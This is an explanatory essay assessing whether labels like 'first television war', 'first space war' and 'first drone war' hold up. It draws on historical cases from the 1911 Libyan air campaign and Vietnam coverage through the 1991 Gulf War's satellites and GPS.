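# How "first war" labels for television, the internet, cyber, drones and AI have held up

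## What it means to call a war a technology's first

A first-war label is a public description of a conflict as the first war of a given technology, such as "the first drone war". Reporters, officers, company founders and scholars have coined such phrases for more than a century. The two oldest well-known ones name a science and omit the word "first", while most since Vietnam name a device or a network.

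| Label | The war |
|---|---|
| The chemists' war | First World War, 1914–18: Britain, France, Russia and later the United States fought Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire |
| The physicists' war | Second World War, 1939–45: the Allies defeated Germany, Italy and Japan |
| The first television war | Vietnam: American troops fought beside South Vietnam against the communist North, mainly from 1965 to 1973 |
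| The first space war, or first information war | The Gulf War, 1991: a coalition under American command drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait |
| The first internet war | Kosovo, 1999: NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its campaign against Kosovo's Albanians |
| The first cyber war | Estonia, 2007: attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic after the government moved a Soviet war memorial |
| The first drone war | Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020: Azerbaijan retook territory from Armenian forces in six weeks |
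| The first TikTok war | Ukraine, from February 2022: Russia's full-scale invasion |
| The first AI war | Several conflicts since 2020, among them Israel's campaigns in Gaza and the war in Ukraine |

A 1967 article, excerpted in MIT Technology Review's *Looking back at the future of warfare* (2019), linked the First World War to chemistry and the Second to physics, then extended the series by suggesting that a third might be linked to mathematics. In that war, two general staffs would meet at a computer centre, simulate the fighting 10,000 times, and reach a settlement based on the printouts.

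### The chemists' war and the physicists' war

Richard Pilcher, the registrar and secretary of Britain's Institute of Chemistry, used the phrase "the chemists' war" in print in 1917. He had already been promoting his profession. *What Our Chemists Are Doing*, a wartime newspaper article, contained a complaint that the public had heard much about British chemists' failings and very little about their successes, followed by his account of the profession's work.

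Later users of the phrase "the chemists' war" have meant different chemicals, and how well it describes World War I depends a good deal on which ones. Hagmann (2017), in *Mobilizing US physics in World War I*, traces the conventional view largely to poison gas. The case for gas is weak. In a lecture reported in the Chemical Institute of Canada's *The Chemists' War*, the historian Hannah Gay put its toll at about three per cent and noted that shells, bombs and firearms killed more efficiently. The case for explosives is much stronger. Every military explosive and propellant needed nitric acid, and Villanova University's *Chemists' War* describes how demand far outran supply and sent firms looking for synthetic nitrates. Freemantle, in *How chemistry underpinned the First World War*, even says that killing on that scale could not have happened without industrial chemicals.

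"The physicists' war" changed its meaning within a few years. Most people who repeat the label now mean the atomic bomb, but it first referred to teaching physics to recruits. David Kaiser, a historian of science at MIT, had always assumed that it referred to radar and the bomb. He explains in Literary Hub's *Why Was WWII Called the ‘Physicists’ War’?* that he found people using it before the United States had entered the war, in popular magazines and open testimony to Congress, where nobody could have been discussing secret weapons. Recruits did not know how to use a protractor, work a basic radio or judge distance from a sound, and physics departments were to drop esoteric nuclear topics and run elementary courses instead. Physics Today's *More than a quantum chimera*, a review of Kaiser's book, credits the phrase to James Conant, the president of Harvard. In 1943 the journal of the American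 Association of Physics Teachers carried an article called "The Schools in a Physicist's War", which drew on a report about school science and the supply of manpower.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a war the first of some technology may be making any of four claims, and usually does not specify which.

- First use: nobody had used the technology in war before.
- Wide use: the forces in that war used it on a large scale.
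- Decisive effect: the war would have gone differently without it.
- Lasting change: later wars would be fought differently because of it.

None of these claims implies the others. An army can use a technology for the first time in quantities too small to matter, or depend heavily on one that no one considers new. People tend to hear the largest claim, but the evidence offered is often for the smallest, first use, because it is the easiest to show and the quickest to report.

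### Aircraft over Libya, 1911–12

The first war with aeroplanes shows how much the claims behind a "first war" label can differ. Italy declared war on the Ottoman Empire on 29 September 1911 to take the Ottoman provinces in what is now Libya. The Italian army sent eleven pilots and its entire stock of aircraft, which was nine machines according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World's First Warplane* (2011).

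The label holds if it means first use. On 1 November Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti flew his monoplane over the oasis of Ain Zara and threw out small grenades by hand, each weighing about a kilo and a half. He had written to his father that he would be really pleased to be the first person to try it. *Episodes in the history of bombing*, by the geographer Derek Gregory on the blog Geographical Imaginations, prints the letters and quotes the military historian Martin van Creveld's list of other firsts, all within about a month: a military flight over enemy territory, an aeroplane directing naval gunfire, wartime wireless between air and ground, and wartime aerial photography. Almost any flight is the first of something if it is described narrowly enough. The sources also disagree on when the flying began. Van Creveld dates the first flight over enemy territory to 22 October, Smithsonian Magazine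 dates the first spying flight to the 23rd, and Zenko (2011), in *Airpower Turns 100*, dates the first reconnaissance mission to the 25th.

The label is weaker if "first" means first wide use. Zenko gives a total of 712 sorties, about two a day over a year-long war, and puts the bombs dropped in the hundreds. The British War Office estimated that bombing killed 26 men on the Ottoman side and wounded 70 from March to June 1912.

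Italy would very likely have won the war without its nine aeroplanes. It imposed a naval blockade, landed some 44,500 troops at the outset (by the count in 1914-1918-Online's *Italo-Turkish War 1911-1912*, 2016), and eventually sent 100,000. Zenko attributes the Ottoman defeat largely to that army, which was far better trained and equipped than its opponents, and judges that air power had little impact. *Why did the Italians go to Libya?* adds that the Ottoman government needed peace with Italy because the First Balkan War had broken out.

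They were still useful, mainly for reconnaissance. Early on, an air patrol spotted advancing Turkish troops, and Italian ground forces surprised and beat them. The Italian commander, General Caneva, wrote that his only certain knowledge came from what his aviators saw. The bombs mostly missed, and according to van Creveld the Italians increasingly replaced them with leaflets calling on the enemy to surrender.

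Lasting change is the hardest criterion to judge. In 1910 France had 36 military aircraft, Germany five and Britain four. By August 1914 Germany had 232, Russia 263 and France 165. Bombing became a central part of war, and the Libyan campaign had impressed Giulio Douhet, the Italian general whose 1921 book argued that air attack would turn every citizen into a combatant. But it is not clear that the Libyan war caused this growth. The Wright brothers had sold aircraft to the American army and to France by 1908, and in August 1911, before the war began, the tyre manufacturer André Michelin was offering to pay for a bombing competition. Bombing mattered little in Libya, and the evidence available in 1912 from Ain Zara did not justify predicting how important it would become over the next thirty years.

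### Why the new crowds out the used

Histories of air power routinely mention Gavotti's grenades, but the landing force that won the war is much less well known. In *The Shock of the Old*, the British historian David Edgerton (2008) offered a general explanation, arguing that most histories of technology are really histories of invention and first use. They move from one debut to the next, although a technology typically reaches its greatest use decades after its debut, and the promoters of new technologies too often set the terms of discussion. A history of what people actually used would show that steam power mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, and that battleships fought more between 1939 and 1945, when they were supposedly obsolete, than between 1914 and 1918.

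In his best-known military comparison, he wrote that the horse contributed more to Nazi conquest than the V-2, the German rocket of 1944–45. Germany built nearly 6,000 of the rockets at a cost of about $500 million. At least 10,000 slave labourers died making them, about twice as many people as the rockets killed, and all the rockets together had less destructive power than one large Allied air raid on a city. Shapin's *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology* cites the book's example of the American 10th Mountain Division, which used more than ten thousand horses and mules in Italy.

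Some steps in Edgerton's argument are weaker than others. He cites an estimate that Germany could have built 24,000 fighters for the price of the V-2. But fighters need fuel, and by his own account Allied bombing had crippled Germany's synthetic oil production, so many of them might have sat on the ground. He also concedes, against his own method, that although the V-2 and the first atomic bombs made little economic sense in 1945, the rocket combined with the hydrogen bomb later did, in terms of destruction per dollar. An assessment that stopped at the early years would have missed this.

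### Testing the claims

Testing a claim of first use means searching for earlier cases and, above all, checking the wording. Adding a qualifier (the first wartime use, the first from an aeroplane, the first by both sides) can keep nearly any such claim true, but makes it less interesting.

Judging whether a technology was widely used requires comparing its use with a total. A few hundred bombs in Libya was a large increase from zero but a tiny number compared with the shells that Italian ships and guns fired. Figures for a new weapon also tend to come from the people who operate it, and they usually measure activity, such as sorties, tonnage and targets struck.

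Showing that a technology was decisive requires estimating what would probably have happened without it. Edgerton borrows his standard from economic historians, who measure a technology's importance by the difference between using it and using the best alternative. The common mistake is to compare it with nothing at all. Robert Fogel applied the standard to American railways by comparing them with canals and wagons. He found that railways had raised output in 1890 by less than five per cent of GDP, so without them the economy would have reached the same size a year or two later. For a weapon, the equivalent question is what the armed forces would have used instead and how much worse they would have done.

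One way to answer is to look at a similar war, or another front of the same war, in which the technology was missing. The match is never close, since wars differ in terrain, training and politics as well as equipment. The other way is to investigate on the ground, as the United States did at the end of the Second World War. Sir Arthur Harris, who commanded Britain's bombers, claimed in 1945 that the heavy bomber had done more than any other weapon to win the war, citing the tonnage dropped and acreage destroyed. The US Strategic Bombing Survey sent more than 1,100 people into the bombed areas behind the advancing armies to find out how the destruction had affected Germany's capacity to fight. They concluded that bombing cities had a negligible effect on production, while the attacks on transport and synthetic oil, both of which Harris had opposed, hurt the whole German war effort. They estimated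 that Japan's war production would have halved by 1945 even without any bombing, because the blockade had already cut off imports. The investigators were American and the practice they condemned was mainly British, which is a reason for some caution, but their survey was still a far better test than Harris's figures.

Judgments about a technology's effect on a war can depend on disputed assumptions about what would have happened without it. The claim that the atomic bombs saved a million American lives assumes that Japan would otherwise have fought on until an invasion. Edgerton thinks Japan was already close to surrender, and gives more weight to the Soviet declaration of war and a change in the surrender terms offered to Japan. Other historians give the bombs a larger role.

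The only way to tell whether a war brought lasting change is to follow later wars and see whether armies kept using the technology once their enemies had adjusted to it. Enemies start adjusting early. In the spring of 1912 Ottoman troops mounted a 90-millimetre gun to fire at Italian aircraft, and the pilots responded by raising their usual height from 2,000 feet to 4,500. A later war's use of the technology is also only weak evidence that the earlier war was the cause, as the Michelin prize suggests.

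### Who issues the labels

The label gives reporters a more exciting story. One headline on Gavotti's flight described terrorised Turks scattering under a "celestial assault", while a correspondent of *The Times* with the Italian army thought people had probably overrated the prospects of bomb-dropping. Kaitlyn Tiffany offered a less cynical explanation in *The Atlantic*, in a line that Nieman Lab quoted: if something is new, perhaps it is not the old story of people dying for no reason.

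A "first war" label gives armed forces prestige and an argument for money. Five days after Gavotti's flight, the Italian General Staff announced that bombing had a "wonderful moral effect" on the Arabs. When Harris made his claim for the heavy bomber, he was also arguing about how to win the next war.

Companies stand to gain sales from a "first war" label. The Wright brothers were offering their machine to the British and American militaries in January 1905, less than two years after it first flew, and both turned them down. A war that seems to prove a product works is more persuasive than many such offers. Edward Tenner, reviewing Edgerton's book in the London Review of Books, observed that hype can win research grants and capital and move share prices. He also cited the sociologists' Thomas theorem, which holds that situations people define as real have real consequences. A government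 that believes a weapon won a war may buy large numbers of it, whether or not the belief is correct.

Scholars and professional bodies gain standing, students and funds from such labels. Pilcher was speaking for chemists, and Conant's phrase helped fill physics classrooms. The physicist Arthur Compton judged that a hundred trained physicists might be worth more than a million infantrymen, and Time reported that scientists and military authorities agreed with him. One American physicist in four was then working on defence.

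Most people who call a war a technology's first do so long before anyone could test more than whether the technology was used there first. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The First TikTok War* (2022) suggested that name for the war in Ukraine on 6 March, ten days after the invasion began.

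## Vietnam as the first television war

Many Americans came to believe that television lost the Vietnam War. On this view, nightly film of blood and burning villages sickened the public and turned it against the war, and the government had to bring the troops home. President Lyndon Johnson, who had sent most of those troops, offered a guarded version to the National Association of Broadcasters on 1 April 1968, the day after he announced that he would not stand for re-election. He said nobody could say exactly what such vivid scenes did to opinion, but he wondered what television would have done during the Battle of the Bulge, or when the North Koreans drove American troops back to Pusan. Mandelbaum's *Vietnam* (1982) takes him to have meant that the United States would have given up on those wars too. Robert Elegant, who had covered Vietnam for the Los Angeles Times, was blunter. A review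 of *The Uncensored War* in that newspaper quotes him as writing that Vietnam was the first war in modern history whose outcome was decided "on the printed page and, above all, on the television screen".

The claim that Vietnam was the first war on television needs some qualifying. Cinemas had shown film of wars since 1914, and television existed during the Korean War of 1950–53, though fewer than half of American homes had a set when it ended. Pach, in *The US News Media and Vietnam*, uses the label to mean that Vietnam was the first war in which most Americans relied mainly on television for news of their troops in battle. That describes how widely television was used, rather than how decisive it was, and it is correct.

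Michael Arlen, the New Yorker's television critic, supplied the best-known phrase for Vietnam as a television war, "living-room war", and meant it ironically. He thought the small screen made the war look no more serious than anything else on television. In his view, the news programmes gave a stylised and distant overview that usually missed the blood and the pain, and may have made the fighting seem ordinary. Years later he remarked on how badly people misremembered television's role in the war.

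### What viewers saw

Film from Vietnam usually reached New York by air a few days after the fighting, because the networks seldom wanted to pay to send pictures by satellite. It was then too old to illustrate the day's news, so producers used it as general background on the war. According to Mandelbaum, the usual footage showed Americans doing something unspecified that seemed to be going well. He thinks viewers saw such film regularly. Scott Althaus, a political scientist at the University of Illinois who has compared American coverage of wars since 1914, thinks it was less common. He told Chamberlain, in *Did news coverage turn Americans against the Vietnam War?*, that the typical picture showed Walter Cronkite, the CBS anchor, sitting in front of a map and describing where the latest battles were.

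Television coverage was mostly friendly to the war, at least until 1967. Anchors spoke of "our" troops and planes and often called the enemy the "Reds". According to American Foreign Relations' *Television*, many combat stories praised American military technology. In July 1966 Howard K. Smith of ABC told a prime-time audience that what the country was doing in Vietnam was "entirely good". Hallin (1986), in *The "Uncensored War"*, drew on hundreds of television reports from 1965 to 1973 and concluded that journalists had stayed close to official perspectives throughout. Mandelbaum attributes this partly to the networks' business position, since they were very profitable, depended on sponsors and local stations, and answered to a federal regulator. After Vice President Spiro Agnew attacked the networks in a 1969 speech, the chairman of CBS ordered his staff to stop commenting on presidential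 speeches immediately afterward, though they later resumed.

Some reports did show the war's brutality. In August 1965 Morley Safer of CBS filmed American marines burning the thatched huts of Cam Ne, one of them using a cigarette lighter, while terrified villagers watched. Johnson telephoned the president of CBS to berate him. Officials investigated whether Safer, a Canadian, was a communist and found no evidence that he was. The military command in Saigon then issued a directive requiring more restraint around civilians, and the marines went back to rebuild the village. The film had changed the military's behavior by alarming officials. Pach calls the story an exception, and public support for the war was still rising when it aired.

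Althaus also argues that Americans had seen more graphic war footage before Vietnam. His team compared combat footage from several wars and found that newsreels of the Second World War and Korea were far more disturbing than television coverage of Vietnam and showed far more death. He gave no figures for how graphic the footage was, so this comparison rests on his summary. During the Second World War, newsreels reached three to six times the share of American adults that all the national television news programmes together reached in 2015 (about eight per cent on average), because most people went to the cinema and everyone who went saw a newsreel.

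His published work on newspapers is consistent with this. Althaus, Swigger and colleagues (2014), in *Uplifting Manhood to Wonderful Heights*, read 1,977 war stories in the New York Times from 125 sampled days, covering five wars from the First World War to Iraq. The newspaper's reporters seldom mentioned casualties in any of them, and how often they did so barely changed, although the wars differed enormously in their losses and in how strictly the government censored the press. Earlier researchers had found that newscasts of the Vietnam years also rarely referred to casualties, apart from the weekly count of the dead that anchors read out on Thursdays.

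### The polls and the famous images

Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake, and researchers usually count those who answered "no" as supporters of the war. According to Althaus, support peaked at 64 per cent in late 1965, fell more or less continuously to about 30 per cent in late 1969, and stayed there. He sees no change in this trend when any of the images that people credit with turning the country against the war appeared. Digital History's *Public Opinion and the Vietnam War* prints most of the Gallup series, so readers can check his interpretation.

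| What people saw | Support in the last poll before | Support in the next polls |
|---|---|---|
| Police chief shoots a bound prisoner during the Tet offensive, February 1968 | 46% (December 1967) | 42% (February 1968), 41% (March), 40% (April) |
| Photographs of the massacre at My Lai, late 1969 | 32% (October 1969) | 33% (January 1970) |
| Photograph of a girl burned by napalm, June 1972 | 28% (May 1971) | The series had ended |

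The largest drop in support between two Gallup polls, from 59 to 49 per cent, came between March and May 1966, when none of the famous images appeared. The polls show no effect from My Lai. The effect of Tet is less clear. Support fell four points between May and December 1967 and eleven points between December 1967 and August 1968, so the decline did steepen, but over months rather than in the week of the broadcast. Gallup also left long gaps between polls, so it could have missed a reaction that faded within a few weeks.

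There is little direct evidence of how the coverage affected viewers. In 1967 the Harris Poll reported that television had made 73 per cent of Americans feel more hawkish, which would contradict the usual belief that it turned viewers against the war. Mueller (1971), in *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam*, found that Harris had actually asked whether the coverage made people feel more like backing up "the boys fighting in Vietnam", and someone can want to support soldiers without wanting more war. Mandelbaum doubts that seeing war up close necessarily turns people against it. The bombing of their own cities did not make civilians in England, Germany, Japan and North Vietnam more reluctant to fight, at least at first.

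### Korea and Vietnam compared

Korea is the nearest thing to a test without television. In both wars the United States fought a communist opponent on the Asian mainland, with limited means, and got a stalemate at best. John Mueller, a political scientist then at the University of Rochester, found that support for both wars fell with the logarithm of total American casualties (killed, wounded and missing). People seemed to react to small losses early in a war and only to large ones later. Support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold, according to a passage from Mueller's 1973 book quoted in Miller's critical blog post, *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"* (2007).

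Mueller's equation for Korea, using only the poll question that matched the Vietnam one, works out as follows:

support (%) = 117.44 − 15.51 × log₁₀(casualties)

Mueller's formula gives 71 per cent support for the war at 1,000 casualties, 55 per cent at 10,000 and 40 per cent at 100,000. About half of this 31-point fall comes with the first 9,000 additional casualties, and the other half takes another 90,000. Mueller later explained this pattern in *The Iraq Syndrome* (2005), arguing that a war loses its reluctant supporters quickly and that the people who remain are harder to shift.

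Vietnam had more television coverage than Korea but kept public support for longer. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iraq war support fell so fast*, a majority called Korea a mistake in March 1952, less than two years after that war began. A majority did not say the same of Vietnam until August 1968, more than three years after the first large deployments. Harry Truman, like Johnson, chose not to run again, and in both elections the Democratic candidate lost to a Republican who promised something different without saying what.

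Mueller's formula has serious problems. Total casualties can only rise, so they will correlate with anything else that moves steadily in one direction, including war-weariness. Miller makes this objection and adds that the Second World War killed far more Americans without a comparable collapse in support. Many researchers now think recent casualties affect support more than the running total does, while others think casualties matter mainly when people expect to lose.

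Sidman and Norpoth (2012) argue in *Fighting to win* that expectations of victory explain public support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Support in one month depends heavily on support the month before, and pollsters had skipped many months in both wars, so they used a Kalman filter, a statistical technique that forecasts the missing months from the available ones. They then allowed for two shocks, China's entry into the Korean War and the Tet offensive, in which communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam from 30 January 1968. The effect of casualties vanished for Korea and shrank by almost two-thirds for Vietnam. They estimate that Tet immediately reduced support by just under three points and that each month's further loss was four-fifths of the previous one, for a total of about 14 points.

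Those 14 points are hard to reconcile with the unbroken decline Althaus describes. Part of the difference probably comes from the polls Sidman and Norpoth added to fill gaps in their data, which asked how well Johnson was handling the war. Approval of his handling usually moved closely with support for the war, but in Gallup's polls before and after Tet, it fell by 13 points while the share calling the war a mistake rose by only four. So some of what they measured may be lost faith in Johnson.

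Their other evidence comes from a Gallup poll taken in late February 1968. About seven in ten of those who thought the United States was making progress supported the war, against two in ten of those who thought it was losing ground. But the causation may run the other way, since people who already dislike a war are likelier to say that it is going badly. Mueller doubts the theory because Americans accepted the withdrawal from Lebanon in 1984, and even the fall of South Vietnam in 1975, without punishing the presidents in office at the time. He concludes that Americans are not especially afraid of defeat.

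None of these explanations depends on television. By Edgerton's standard, television should be compared with the best alternative, which in the 1960s meant newspapers, magazines, radio and newsreels. Any of them could report the number of dead. In August 1967, Bert Quint called the war a stalemate on CBS a day after R. W. Apple had done so on the front page of the New York Times. In 1969, Life magazine printed the faces of 242 Americans who had died in a single week, which moved the NBC anchor David Brinkley to speak about the men behind the numbers. Even the best-remembered images reached most people as still photographs. NBC and ABC showed film of the execution in Saigon, but many more people saw Eddie Adams's photograph of it. Polls at the time found that Americans trusted television more than other news, so it may have had some additional effect, but nobody has measured how much.

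### Tet, Cronkite and the protesters

The best evidence for some influence comes from the Tet offensive. Peter Braestrup, who had reported on it for the Washington Post, spent years studying the coverage. He argued in *Big Story* (1977) that journalists had badly misreported the offensive as a defeat for the United States and South Vietnam, when the attackers had suffered enormous losses and failed to set off the general uprising they expected. Later work on North Vietnamese records has supported him on the military result. But he blamed newspapers, magazines and wire services as much as television, and he attributed the error to journalistic habits rather than political bias.

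Pach defends the best of the reporters. After visiting Vietnam, Walter Cronkite told viewers on 27 February 1968 that the United States was "mired in stalemate". Pach notes that this closely resembled the government's private assessments, which emphasised how exposed the cities were and how much the programme to secure the countryside had suffered. Johnson supposedly said that if he had lost Cronkite, he had lost the American people. Pach's source for the remark is an interview he conducted with Johnson's former press secretary in 1999, more than thirty years later.

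The administration had also made the shock of Tet worse by raising expectations. In the autumn of 1967 Johnson ran what his staff called the Progress Campaign, with leaks to friendly journalists and speeches claiming the war was nearly won. The share of Americans who thought their forces were making progress rose from 33 to 50 per cent in five months. Then people saw fighting in the grounds of the American embassy. Mandelbaum thinks earlier television film of anonymous, apparently successful patrols may have fed the optimism that Tet destroyed, which would have added to the damage to the war effort.

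Mandelbaum sees a larger role for television in the antiwar movement, which had no equivalent during the Korean War. He thinks television showed people in one part of the country that others shared their feelings, and how to express them in public, though he does not think it created the opposition. Organisers could not afford to buy airtime, so they planned demonstrations to get a few minutes on the evening news, where speeches, crowds and clashes with police made good pictures.

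It is much harder to say whether the movement shortened the war. Its members were concentrated at select colleges and among families with political influence, and they gave time and money to antiwar candidates in the low-turnout primaries of 1968 and 1972. Protesters met Johnson wherever he went in his last year in office. But most Americans disliked the movement even more than they disliked the war, and Richard Nixon, who succeeded Johnson, won votes by running against it. Until 1968, people who thought the war was a mistake were as likely to want a sharp escalation as a withdrawal. Mandelbaum leaves the question open. Mueller thinks the protests may have cost the antiwar cause some support. Support for the war reached a new low in August 1968, just after the televised Republican convention, and he suggested that seeing respectable conservatives denounce the war might have persuaded people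 whom the protesters never reached, though he conceded that support had been falling all spring.

### Keeping reporters at a distance

Johnson regretted that his government had not censored the press in Vietnam, as commanders had done in the Second World War and Korea, and said in October 1967 that this was "because we are fools". His information officers had rejected censorship because it was unworkable with hundreds of reporters in the country and would look as though they had something to hide. By 1971 commanders were trying to limit access instead. When South Vietnamese troops invaded Laos that year with American air support, officers restricted air transport, citing the danger from anti-aircraft guns, which kept many reporters in rear areas. The networks still got film of exhausted soldiers returning by helicopter, which looked like a defeat, and ABC devoted half an evening newscast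 to its correspondents' complaints about obstruction.

Some military leaders came away convinced that the press had turned a victory into a defeat, and Pach connects that belief to the limits on reporters in later wars. Britain had the first chance to handle the press differently when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in April 1982. The government sent a fleet to retake them, with about thirty journalists and technicians aboard, all of them British. Officials vetted the journalists' reports, and the journalists depended on the navy to send anything home. Some television film took around three weeks to reach London, far longer than film from Vietnam had taken to reach New York, partly because of the distance. Britain won in ten weeks, and such a short and successful campaign would probably have kept public support anyway, so the war is weak evidence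 on whether the controls protected it.

The United States went further in Grenada, the Caribbean island that it invaded in October 1983 to remove a Marxist military government. Commanders cited secrecy and safety as reasons for keeping reporters off the island for the first two days, when most of the fighting took place. The invasion succeeded with few American deaths, but even the military had doubts about how it had treated the press. Mueller (2000), in *Public Opinion as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy*, records that Norman Schwarzkopf, a senior officer in the operation, listed "our alienation of the press" among its failings, along with poor intelligence and bad communications.

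After protests from news organisations, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked Winant Sidle, a retired general who had run the military's press office in Saigon, to work out new rules. The Sidle Commission's 1984 report recommended that officers plan for reporters when they planned an operation, and that they take a pool where open coverage was impossible. A pool is a small group of reporters who share their reports with everyone else. The Pentagon then set up a standing pool. When American forces invaded Panama in December 1989, they brought the pool in after the main assault had begun.

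Some defence planners drew a different lesson from Vietnam, about casualties. *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War* (Lorell and Kelley, 1985), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, reports interviews with thirteen senior officials of the period and concludes that casualties were probably the most important single cause of falling support. In 1965 George Ball, a senior State Department official, had warned that support would decline as it had in Korea, but his colleagues largely ignored him. The study advised designing strategies, forces and weapons to keep American losses low. It grew out of an Air Force project on unmanned systems that could fight for allies in the Third World with few Americans at risk. Miller objects that heavy use of air power to spare American soldiers kills large numbers of civilians, which can make a war like the one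 in Iraq harder to end. The advice also relies on the casualty explanation that Sidman and Norpoth later called largely spurious. Limiting losses would have been sensible whatever the polls showed, but the claim that it would keep the public behind a war is weaker than the planners assumed.

### The "CNN war" and the embedded reporters

By 1991 television news no longer had to wait for film. CNN, an American cable channel that had broadcast news around the clock since 1980, had reporters in a Baghdad hotel when the coalition began bombing the city in January, and they described the attack live. One of them, Peter Arnett, had covered Vietnam for the Associated Press. Those broadcasts led people to call the Gulf War "the CNN war." Reporters had far less freedom with the coalition's own army. In Saudi Arabia, officers escorted them in pools and reviewed their reports before release, and most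 journalists never got near the fighting. As a result, American viewers could hear uncensored reports from Baghdad but saw mostly supervised pictures of American troops.

Live coverage from a city under attack was new on that scale, but any effect on the war is hard to find. Mueller infers from the polls that Americans might have tolerated between 1,000 and 2,000 battle deaths to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Fewer than 200 Americans died in battle and the fighting lasted six weeks, so public support was never seriously tested.

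People expected more lasting change from the "CNN effect", the idea that constant pictures of suffering force governments to intervene abroad and pictures of dead soldiers force them to withdraw. In June 2003 Air & Space Forces Magazine still presented Vietnam as its forerunner. Mueller is sceptical, mainly because of the wars in Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Reporters there pressed hard for intervention, and President Bill Clinton complained that they were doing their "damnedest" to get him into a war. The American public paid little attention except when the government was deciding to send troops or an American pilot was missing, and never became enthusiastic about sending them. Somalia is weaker evidence for the effect than it first appears, because support for the mission was already falling before a firefight killed 18 American soldiers there in October 1993, after which the United States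 withdrew. Clinton's complaint does suggest that television put pressure on politicians, as Safer's film had in 1965, even when it left voters unmoved.

For the invasion of Iraq in 2003 the Pentagon reversed its approach and invited reporters in. Several hundred of them lived and travelled with military units, an arrangement called embedding, after agreeing not to reveal positions or future operations. Officials wanted to get their own account out before the Iraqi government could spread a false one. Embedded reporters had much better access than the pools had, though they mostly saw the war from one side. Even so, studies cited by Althaus and colleagues found that only a fraction of American and British television stories about the invasion mentioned casualties of any kind. Althaus told Chamberlain that the newsreels of earlier wars had shown dead combatants more graphically than CNN did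 in Iraq.

The military also tried to keep photographs of flag-draped coffins from the public, but support for the Iraq war still fell faster than support for the Vietnam war had. By early 2005, after about 1,500 American combat deaths, more than half of Americans called the Iraq war a mistake. A similar share had said so about Vietnam at the time of Tet, after nearly 20,000. Mueller attributes the difference to people seeing less at stake in Iraq, since the weapons of mass destruction used to justify the invasion did not exist. He also argues that nobody needed pictures of coffins to know that soldiers were dying. The most shocking images of the war, which showed American guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, came from the guards' own cameras, which the rules for reporters did not cover. They appeared in 2004, two years before journalists began to call Iraq the "YouTube war", and the drop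 in support that followed mostly reversed in time.

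## The 1991 Gulf War as the first space and information war

The 1991 Gulf War was called "the CNN war" for how people at home watched it, and the first space war and the first information war for how the coalition fought it. The last two labels rest on the idea that an army will win with few losses if it can see its enemy and quickly pass what it sees to its weapons. American officers had promised this during the Vietnam War and had already tried to achieve it.

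### The automated battlefield

In an October 1969 speech, General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff and former commander of American forces in Vietnam, predicted that in future wars enemy forces would be "located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously" with data links, computers and automated fire control (excerpted in *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*). He thought the first solutions to the problem of finding the enemy in Vietnam already made it possible to picture such a battlefield.

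The most ambitious of those solutions was Igloo White. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) traces it to 1966, when Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was losing faith in the bombing of North Vietnam. He asked a group of university scientists, the Jasons, whether a barrier could stop troops and supplies moving south. They proposed mines and sensors, partly along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied the communist forces. Senior commanders opposed the plan, including Westmoreland, who called it "a noble idea" but highly theoretical, because no fence would hold without soldiers to cover it with fire. The government eventually cancelled the part that was to cross Vietnam, and the Air Force ran the part in Laos.

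Aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors along the trail, in strings of five or six so that at least three in each would survive. Some hung from the trees by parachute and picked up the sound of engines and voices. Others stuck in the ground like darts and detected vibration. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the weak radio signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where two IBM computers, the most powerful then available, matched each signal to the position of its sensor. Analysts could then work out a convoy's speed and direction and tell pilots where to intercept it, sometimes within five minutes. In broad outline, the system was a forerunner of today's target-recommendation software.

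The sensors could not pinpoint a truck, so crews bombed the whole zone in which it was probably driving, and what they had hit was open to dispute. The Air Force headquarters in Saigon announced how many trucks it had destroyed or damaged each dry season, when most of the traffic moved, and other officials routinely reduced the figures. Senate staff wrote in 1971 that most officials cut them by about 30 per cent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut the pilots' claims by 75 per cent.

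| Dry season | Trucks claimed | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

The Senate staff were doubtful because the claim for the last season far exceeded the number of trucks that American embassy officials believed North Vietnam had. This reason is weaker than it sounds, since North Vietnam's allies kept sending trucks and a damaged truck could be repaired and hit again. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported. He said that this did not prove the claims, and it shows only that they were possible.

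The sensors' contribution is even harder to judge. The published figures do not separate the trucks that Igloo White found from the rest, and the most effective truck-killer, the AC-130 gunship, mostly found targets with its own equipment. The North Vietnamese destroyed some sensors, drove animals past others, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool those that detected human sweat and urine. In 1972 their tanks came all the way down the trail without setting off an alarm. *The War against Trucks*, an Air Force history, says that a determined enemy may blunt advanced technology, but that what fails on one battlefield may succeed years later on another. Iraq's army was a far easier target in 1991 because it sat for weeks in open desert.

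### Satellites and the "first space war"

*Not Ready for the First Space War* (Bruger, 1995) credits the phrase "first space war" to General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force's chief of staff during the Gulf War. McPeak asked people to imagine the war without instant satellite communications, weather coverage from space or warning of Iraqi missile launches. Airman Magazine's *Preparing For A Storm* adds imagery from the civilian Landsat programme to these examples, and calls the war the first real combat use of GPS, the satellite navigation system.

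A GPS receiver works out its position by comparing timing signals from several satellites. GPS helped the ground forces most. The coalition moved two army corps far to the west and sent them around the end of the Iraqi line, across desert with few landmarks. Without GPS, the columns would have relied on compasses and dead reckoning, and would probably have moved more slowly and got lost more often.

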